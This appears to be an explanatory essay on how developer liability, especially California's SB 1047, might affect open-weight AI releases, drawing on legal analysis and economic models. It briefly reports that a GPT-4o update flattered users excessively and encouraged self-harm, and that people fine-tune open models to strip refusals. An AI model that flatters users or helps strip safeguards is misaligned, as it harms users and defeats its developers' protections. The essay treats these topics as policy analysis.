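# Would Developer Liability Discourage Open-Weight AI Releases, and Would Large Firms Comply?

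## What is an open-weight release, and what would developer liability change?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developer liability is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model causes or helps cause. American lawmakers have proposed creating or extending this duty for the most powerful models, and much of the dispute over their bills concerns how developers would respond. Opponents predict that developers, especially small ones, would stop publishing weights, and that companies would leave any state or country that passed such a law. Supporters reply that the rules apply only to the largest firms, which would comply because the rules would still apply to them if they left. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set the pattern for this dispute.

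A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets their values, and for leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can use the model without paying for that training. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, adjusts the weights and so changes how the model behaves. A firm might fine-tune a general model on medical notes or on a minority language that the original developer neglected. The result is a derivative model. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use the same technique to remove those refusals.

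People often call open-weight models "open source", usually loosely, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves. Closed models vary in how much access they allow. Some developers offer a model only through a chat application, others let outside programmers send it requests, and a few let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are published, because the developer then gives up exclusive control over how others use it.

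### What a developer gives up by publishing

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). OpenAI took a milder step in April 2025, when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o case with this release, which OpenAI could not reverse and which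 people were downloading more than three million times a month from one hosting site.

A developer cannot recall published weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, because they run it on their own hardware or on rented computers. Kapoor and colleagues point out a partial exception, which is that commercial services hosting open models know which ones they are running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. When someone misuses the model, the developer has no account to close. A licence can forbid the misuse, but criminals are unlikely to obey it. The developer can release a repaired version, but it protects only the people who install it, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observed in *Open-Sourcing Highly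 Capable Foundation Models* that malicious users have good reason not to.

Closed release does not make a model safe. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the protections around closed models "decidedly imperfect" because users bypass safeguards with prompts, and customers can sometimes remove them by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. But a developer that notices can cut off the customer's access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw weights it has already published, which gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait.

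Open-weight releases also have real benefits. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights. According to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026), they argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. A clinic can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights, and closed developers regularly retire models that earlier experiments relied on. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open developers generally do not see the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their products, and that some research needs the training data, which an open-weight release need not include.

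The main risk is misuse. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It is less clear how much danger open release adds to what closed models and ordinary web searches already make possible (the "marginal risk"). Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured this added risk. Seger and colleagues had by then concluded that some future models would be too risky to open, at least at first. Models have become far more capable since, so the 2024 finding now offers little reassurance. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, treat misuse of frontier open models as a serious concern, but add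 that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mostly from well-resourced attackers.

### One cyberattack under three liability rules

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that writes software well and refuses to help with hacking. Someone fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals and uses it to attack a hospital group's computers. The group spends $80 million restoring its systems and loses weeks of revenue, and an equipment failure caused by the attack injures a patient. The police never find the attacker, so the hospital group and the patient seek compensation from the developer.

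Under negligence, claimants would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. They might argue that it never tested how easily a stranger could remove the model's refusals, or that it tested this and released the model despite the result. The duty does not depend on a contract, because a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article on Lawfare explains. It protects people and property much more firmly than income. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, so the patient would have a simpler claim than the hospital group, which would be suing for lost revenue.

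Under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, but the developer could not defend itself by proving that it had tested thoroughly. American courts apply strict liability in only a few settings, such as activities they class as abnormally dangerous, and several legal scholars want to extend it to advanced AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* makes their case that present US law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and limits punitive damages. Ramakrishnan objects that much of the good a powerful model does goes to people other than its developer, so a developer that is liable for harm regardless of care may hold back or restrict models that the public would be better off having. This objection applies most strongly to a developer that gives its weights away, since it earns nothing directly from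 most of the people who benefit.

Product liability makes manufacturers and some sellers liable for injury and damage caused by defective products. It is only partly strict, although lawyers often describe it that way. The newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in the United States, influential guidance to judges in 1998 moved claims about a product's design to a test that weighs risks against utility, which is closer to negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product, and product liability would not cover many open releases because it generally requires commercial sale or distribution.

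European law is clearer about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts it as one, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". Only natural persons can claim, and not for property that they use exclusively for professional purposes. The injured patient might therefore have a case against the developer, while the hospital group would have to seek recovery of its $80 million bill under other law. The patient would still face the difficult question of whether the model was defective when the developer published it, because strangers could strip its refusals, or became defective only when the attacker stripped them.

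### Compensation, fines and disclosure

Negligence, strict liability and product liability are all ways of compensating victims. Debates about "AI liability" often include two other kinds of law that work differently.

A compensation rule lets someone who has been harmed sue the developer. The victim receives the money, and the amount grows with the damage. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a rule of this kind, the CLAIM Act, which would ease lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

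A safety-duty rule requires developers to take certain precautions, and the government enforces it, typically with fines. The fines go to the state, and a developer can break the rule before anyone is harmed. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft of this general type. It would place a duty of care on AI firms and, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, let the government block unsafe models.

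Transparency laws require less of developers than liability would. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Ramakrishnan lists among recent statutes, require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. A developer that breaks such a law faces a fine but has no duty under that law to compensate the hospital group or the patient.

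One bill can contain more than one kind of rule. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general called for legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Each kind of rule needs to be considered separately because evidence about one does not apply to another. If developers keep publishing weights after a transparency law takes effect, we can infer that they can tolerate paperwork, but not how they would respond to a possible $80 million claim over an attack they could neither see nor stop.

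### What a developer might do

A developer facing a new liability rule could meet its requirements, accept the remaining legal risk and publish as before. It could also take more precautions before publishing. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, for example, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, or give access to gradually larger groups before releasing the weights to everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the training data was ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Filtering has limits that are relevant to the hospital example. Casper and colleagues describe good results for knowledge about biological weapons, at least one failed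 attempt, and an open question about skills such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The developer could instead withhold the model or its weights, either by keeping the model out of the jurisdiction concerned or by offering it only as a service. Relocation is a bigger step, in which a company moves its headquarters, staff or development work elsewhere. Opponents of liability bills often predict both, but a company can easily do one without the other.

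Developers can also comply lawfully by withholding weights, because a liability rule makes them pay for certain harms but does not require them to publish. Anthropic, a leading developer, had released no open-weight models when Masnick (2026) wrote about its position on them in July 2026. A company in that position could obey every liability rule now under discussion without releasing a downloadable model. The claims that firms would comply and that liability would discourage releases can therefore both be true, even of the same firm, and evidence for one does not refute the other.

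A chilling effect is the loss of lawful and useful activity because people fear legal consequences. If a developer instead withholds a model because the harm it would probably do outweighs its value, the liability rule has worked as intended. Both cases reduce the number of releases, so comparing counts from before and after a law cannot distinguish them.

Liability would also affect developers differently. Some small organisations, such as EleutherAI, a research group that publishes what it builds, train models from scratch. They decide for themselves whether to release, and they have little money for lawyers or damages. Large companies are best able to comply because they can pay for testing, insurance and litigation. They can also stop publishing most easily, because they can sell access to a closed model if publishing seems too risky.

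Small firms that fine-tune other people's models are in a different position from both, although speakers on either side tend to group them with "small developers". They are downstream users who become developers of derivative models, and their own legal exposure comes from what they change. Under the EU directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect, but this may be hard when fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the model. A law that applied only to the largest companies would give a five-person firm no new legal duties, but the firm would have to find another model to build on if those companies stopped publishing weights.

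## What did California's SB 1047 propose, and what harm to open releases was predicted?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported, and both chambers approved an amended version at the end of August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators had rewritten much of the text by then. Several of the best-known warnings about open models date from early August or before and concern wording that is not in the final bill.

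### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on anyone who trained a "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, whose total is a common measure of a model's scale) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that much computing. The bill would therefore have applied at first only to models that nobody had yet released.

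A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. The bill did not exempt open weights, non-profit developers or small companies, and it treated giving a model to the public the same as selling it.

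The duties concerned "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The hospital attack in the previous section, which injured one patient and cost $80 million to repair, would have been well below that threshold.

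### Duties, lawsuits and penalties

Under SB 1047 as proposed, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

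To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. This standard is close to ordinary negligence. But the bill would also have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This could have been the stricter rule for a developer planning to publish weights, because the developer might test carefully and find that the model was dangerous and that no available safeguard would survive fine-tuning by others.

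Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Victims kept their existing rights to sue but gained no new ones. A developer could face civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. The bill didn't cap damages, so after a $500 million cyberattack they could have been far larger than the penalty.

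SB 1047 would therefore mainly have imposed safety duties, with an added power to recover damages. It would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to the developer's products. This mattered especially for open releases, because a developer could not have used its licence to pass that risk to the people who downloaded its model.

### What the amendments changed

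Legislators made major changes to SB 1047 in June and again in mid-August, when the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with "significant amendments" (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). The table compares the text available to critics at the start of August with the final bill.

| Provision | Text before the August amendments | Final bill |
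|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" that it will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Shutdown | Every covered model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost above $10 million |
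| Link between model and harm | "Causing or enabling" | "Causing or materially enabling" |
| Yearly statement to the state | A certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no perjury clause |

The draft required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance", which described a result, and the draft's only explanation of the phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care" is a standard of conduct that judges have long experience of applying. Under that standard, a developer that had tested properly and taken sensible precautions would have had a defence to a claim of carelessness even if a catastrophe followed.

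In a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said that recent changes to the bill had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement ended once a model left its developer's possession. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), replied on 2 August that this limit applied only to derivatives, not to the original model. The firm was right about the wording, and the August amendments extended the limit to the original model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener pointed to this limit and the $10 million threshold as responses to the open-source community.

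One earlier change was less favourable to open developers. The spring draft counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, which is close to the marginal-risk test that some researchers recommend. According to the committee's analysis, this test might let a robot on a stabbing spree escape the bill because its maker could have used a knife instead. The June amendments replaced the test with an exception for publicly accessible information, which would not help a developer whose model carried out an attack by itself.

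### Liability for a stranger's misuse

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the most direct prediction about open releases in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024. She pointed out that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies have made them available. She argued that because the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." She accepted that the dangers of open models might one day justify this, but for now she preferred the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had recommended in July that the government monitor open weights without restricting them.

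Others made similar arguments. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that an early draft could make developers of large models liable for what users did with them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Meta was in a good position to know how it would react to such a rule, but it opposed the bill and so had a reason to overstate the harm.

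Wiener answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He discussed the bill's scope, the shutdown rule and her warning that companies might leave California, but did not directly answer her point about misuse by others, which he had addressed in earlier letters. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), published in May, he wrote that people could already sue a developer of any size whose model caused harm, because California law requires everyone to take reasonable care. He had personally rejected proposals for automatic liability and for lawsuits by members of the public. He thought that a single plaintiff with limited resources would pursue only the worst violators, and that specific duties would make it clearer to developers what the law required.

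This is a good answer to anyone who thought that defeating SB 1047 would leave developers free of liability, but a weaker one to Lofgren, who was predicting how developers would behave. A company may largely ignore an untested negligence claim and still take seriously a statute that lists its duties and lets the state enforce them. Wiener also described the exposure too narrowly in July, when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. The final text also allowed civil penalties for violations that caused lesser injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety.

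Andreessen Horowitz disputed Wiener's account of existing law, arguing that contracts govern most software use and that courts bar many negligence claims for purely economic loss when a contract exists. This is true of customers, but it has little bearing on the catastrophes in the bill, because someone injured in an attack on a power grid has no contract with the company whose model the attacker used.

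The Assembly committee's analysis supported the bill but raised the most serious doubt about responsibility for altered models. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for its model until somebody else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysis concluded. It compared rough figures for training and fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore alter a model substantially without coming near the threshold at which responsibility passed to them.

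The committee's solution let a regulator adjust the computing threshold from 2027. The August amendments then added the $10 million condition, which protected small firms that fine-tune models. But it also meant that nobody who spent less than that would take over responsibility from the original developer, however low the regulator set the computing threshold. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to consider the most likely kind of tampering.

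SB 1047's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a developer might have argued that copies altered for less were outside the bill altogether. That argument would have been hard to defend, because the developer's tests of the original model had to cover what others could do by modifying it, and the bill's definition of modification expressly included removing safeguards.

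The amendments addressed only part of Lofgren's objection. They gave a careful developer a better defence and required a closer connection between the model and the harm, but an open-weight developer still had to anticipate changes to its model that it could not see or reverse.

### Duties that a general-purpose tool might not meet

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, argued in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that the duties would be impossible to meet. He compared a model to a word processor, calculator or web browser, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody ever uses them to do harm. If the law made the makers liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools. He added that less open development would reduce safety, because fewer outsiders could examine models and find their faults.

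Mozilla (2024) raised a similar objection in a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that no one will type a ransom note with it. They asked legislators to define "reasonable assurance" and to reconsider the requirement for tests to establish it, especially for derivative models. They supported the bill's general aim and welcomed its plan for a public computing cluster.

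Wiener replied that the bill required less than these critics supposed. He wrote in May that developers had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that reducing it to zero "would be impossible". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made the same point to another opponent in *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that the bill did not require developers to predict every use and concerned only a short list of extreme harms.

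The word-processor comparison does not fit the final bill well. A ransom note is not a critical harm under the bill, and a word processor helps a kidnapper almost no more than a pen would, whereas a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in a power company's network contributes a great deal to the attack. The change to reasonable care also removed the phrase that Mozilla and its partners had found too vague.

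Their doubts about testing were harder to answer. Lofgren, too, complained that developers had no standard evaluations to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. Wiener pointed to draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued in July, and to safety testing that the largest companies had already promised. The final bill told developers to "consider" such guidance. This gave them flexibility, but also meant nobody could say in advance which tests a court would accept as sufficient for a model that anyone might alter. A developer that guessed wrong would have been unable to fix the mistake by restricting access once it had published the weights.

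Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in the law school's interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the changes to the bill had reduced the harm to open developers. He thought compliance would still be a significant burden, partly because these developers cannot track what others do to their code or make sure that an off switch works. The final text resolved the off-switch problem by not requiring developers to disable copies outside their control. It only partly resolved the tracking problem, since it required developers to take reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible", to ensure that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to that model.

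### The loss of models that others build on

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was more concerned about people who would never train a covered model. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem*, Li (2024) predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively" and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and few institutions could replace those models with their own. She also argued that, under the shutdown rule, programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they thought its developer could delete it.

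Under the bill, someone who had downloaded a model could have kept using it after its developer shut down every copy under its own control, so the fear of deletion was unfounded. In its June analysis, the committee assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch", and the August amendments left no reasonable doubt about this.

Li's other argument does not depend on a kill switch. Students who studied covered models and start-ups that adapted them cheaply would have lost something if liability had made large companies slower to publish weights. As Wiener repeatedly emphasised, the bill imposed no duties on either group, but whether they would have been harmed depends on what the companies with duties would have done.

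Wiener's other answer was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Even Lofgren and Mozilla liked it, but it would have started only if legislators later funded it. Access to computing would also have been a poor substitute for free access to a model that cost more than $100 million to train.

Andreessen Horowitz made the boldest prediction. In *SB 1047 what you need to know*, an interview on the firm's website, its speaker said the bill's legal risks would leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed". The bill's text gives little support for so sweeping a claim. Every open model available that summer was below the threshold, and researchers could have kept using and altering all of them. A more plausible fear is that developers would stop releasing the very largest models freely, and open research would gradually fall further behind.

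### Llama 3.1 405B and the moving threshold

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a computing threshold that looked high in 2024 would soon apply to many more firms. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 percent of that threshold. SB 1047's duties for developers would therefore not have applied to its release.

The firm's August letter gives a different impression. It lists Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and probably GPT-4 as existing models that exceeded a threshold in the bill. That threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. None of the three had reached 10^26 FLOP, so none was a covered model.

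The bill might well have covered a successor to Llama. The same letter cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained a year after Llama 3.1 405B would use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Meta would pass the threshold after roughly eight months. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong about the models of 2024 but had good reason to expect the bill to cover the next generation of open models soon.

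The $100 million condition makes it less certain how far the bill's coverage would have spread. At 10^18 operations per dollar, training with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before meeting the cost condition. Andreessen Horowitz invoked Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and more powerful chips, and recalled export controls from the 1990s whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. That comparison fits a limit based on computing alone. Under a fixed dollar threshold, cheaper chips exempt more models, and coverage spreads only if companies spend more on each model.

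The bill could have covered start-ups. Wiener said that it did not apply to them, but the text contained no test of company size, so he was in effect predicting that no start-up would spend $100 million on training one model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several of its start-ups had each raised well over that amount. Money raised from investors is not the same as the computing cost of a single model, but a start-up that did spend that much on one would have had the same duties as Google, even if it had few staff and little revenue.

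Mozilla and its partners also worried that a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have too much freedom to change the thresholds. The amendments largely addressed this concern. The final bill dropped the division and gave the job of revising the thresholds to an existing agency. That agency would have had to consult the open-source community and get approval from a nine-member board, with one seat for a member of that community. It could not have lowered the dollar thresholds.

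Suppose Meta had trained a successor with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $160 million. SB 1047 would have required Meta to test the model before publishing it, including for what other people could do by altering it. If the tests found no serious ability to help with a critical harm, Meta could have published the weights. It would still have had to commission yearly audits, but it would not have had to control the downloaded copies. A five-person company could then have fine-tuned the model without taking on any duties under the bill.

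If the tests had shown that cheap fine-tuning would turn the model into an effective weapon against power grids, and Meta had found no lasting safeguard, the bill would probably have prohibited publication. Wiener would have regarded that as the bill working properly, and it is hard to call it a chilling effect. The disputed cases lie between these two, where the tests are ambiguous and the company's lawyers have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. A first violation that caused harm could have cost Meta up to $16 million in penalties, which is little for a company of its size, so its decision would have depended much more on its view of the risk of damages.

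### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not cite harm to open models as a reason for rejecting the bill, and never mentioned open models or open weights. His main complaint was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

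Andreessen Horowitz feared the bill's threshold would cover too many developers, while Newsom thought it might miss dangerous ones. He also warned in general terms about curtailing innovation, and his veto message may not reveal everything that influenced him. Axios reported that he was working with Li, among others, on next steps. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

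We can learn little from the veto about whether SB 1047 would have discouraged open releases. No developer had to decide whether to publish weights under the bill, and no large company had to choose between complying and leaving the California market.

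## Why might liability affect an open release more than a closed one?

Without a real case to observe, economic theory can at least show which legal costs would matter to which developers. A developer that cares only about money will publish a model's weights if

B > F + p × min(sD, A)

B is what the developer itself gains from publishing. F is the fixed legal cost, such as audits and lawyers' fees, which it pays even if nothing goes wrong. The probability that the release leads to harm for which the developer is liable is p. D is the total damages, s is the share a court assigns to the developer, and A is the most the developer can pay. The last term uses the smaller of sD and A because a firm cannot lose more than it has.

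### A large firm and a small one

The following example uses invented figures. Publishing a model might lead to a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, and a court would order the developer to pay half. A large firm would gain $10 million from publishing the model. A small firm would gain $3 million and has $20 million in assets.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $10 million | $3 million |
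| Most it could lose in court | $250 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost at 5% risk, no fixed cost | $12.5 million | $1 million |
| Decision | Does not release | Releases |
| Expected cost at 1% risk, $5 million fixed cost | $7.5 million | $5.2 million |
| Decision | Releases | Does not release |

Expected damages deter firms with assets to lose, while fixed costs deter small firms. If there were no fixed cost, the large firm would publish at any risk below 4 percent and the small firm at any risk below 15 percent.

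Arguments about small developers often conflate these two costs. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025), a law professor who favours strict liability, responds to one such argument from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Frazier had warned that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. If he is right, the likely reason is the cost of keeping up with many sets of rules rather than the cost of damages, since a small firm could leave most of a very large award unpaid.

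The formula is a simplification. A research group may publish for scientific reasons, so B has to include the value the group places on publishing. A developer may also accept a higher F to get a lower p, since spending on tests can reduce the risk.

### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can usually sell access to a model instead of publishing its weights, and will do so if that leaves it better off. Closed models bring in subscriptions and usage fees. Once anyone can download the weights, other companies can run the same model and charge less, so the developer must rely more on indirect gains such as reputation.

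In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model this trade-off as a game between a company that trains a general model and a specialist that fine-tunes it. The company chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1. As openness rises, the company trades its negotiated share of the revenue for a reputational benefit. It saves on hosting, because users run the model themselves, but spends more on documentation and managing safety risks. Without regulation, companies with stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed, even when openness would greatly improve their reputation, because a strong model sells well without a specialist's improvements.

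Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and penalises companies that fall short. This resembles the EU AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties. A moderate minimum can lead a company to open a weak model, which benefits both firms. If the minimum is too high, the company pays the penalty and stays closed, leaving both firms worse off with no benefit to anyone else. Under the harshest combinations of minimum and penalty, the company releases nothing.

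This game suggests that liability would matter most for models between the strongest and the weakest, which can cause serious harm but which their developers would still rather publish. Companies would keep many of their strongest models closed anyway, and weak models can do little damage. The game cannot show how much liability would discourage openness, because its penalty falls on closed models and it has no accidents or victims.

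Publishing weights can also be profitable. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer, a customer that adapts its model, and a rival that arrives later. Greater openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt but can also make the rival's model easier to use. The developer's best level of openness first falls and then rises as the customer's experience with its model becomes more important. A company may also publish weights to set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's paid service. But a firm that earns little from a product and could face large liability for it has reason to stop supplying it, as makers of materials for medical implants once did.

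Openness also prolongs the risk, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer closed access first and publish only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling a disastrous attack. A developer that spots the danger and withdraws a closed model after a year has run a 1 percent risk. If it had published the weights, the risk would continue, reaching almost 5 percent over five years.

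Liability can therefore lead a firm to keep a model closed even when publishing it would still be profitable. To continue the invented example, suppose the large firm could earn $8 million by offering its model as a closed service, with a 1 percent risk of the attack, or $10 million by publishing it, with a 3 percent risk. Without liability, it would publish. With liability, it would earn $2.5 million after expected damages if it published and $5.5 million if it offered the closed service, so it would keep the model closed.

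However, open-weight developers may have less to fear from damages than their loss of control suggests. Since the developer has no record of who runs its model, victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance of escaping a lawsuit as one of the main reasons to prefer safety regulation to liability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Courts might also put most of the blame on whoever removed the safeguards, which would lower s.

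### Activity levels

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why liability rules matter even when everyone is careful. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he compared the incentives the two rules create, and his best-known point is about how much of a risky activity people undertake. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* illustrates this point with driving. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, so careful drivers drive too much.

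Suppose an activity is worth b to the person doing it, reasonable precautions cost x, and the expected harm that remains after those precautions is r. If nobody else benefits, the activity is worthwhile when b is greater than x + r. Under negligence, a person who takes those precautions pays x but not r, so they go ahead whenever b is greater than x. Under strict liability, the same person pays both.

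Suppose the large firm in the invented example has done everything a court would require, and a 5 percent risk remains. If courts applied negligence perfectly, the firm would owe nothing, so it would publish the model for a gain of $10 million even though the expected harm is $25 million. Under strict liability for half of the harm, the firm would expect to pay $12.5 million, more than it would gain, and would not publish.

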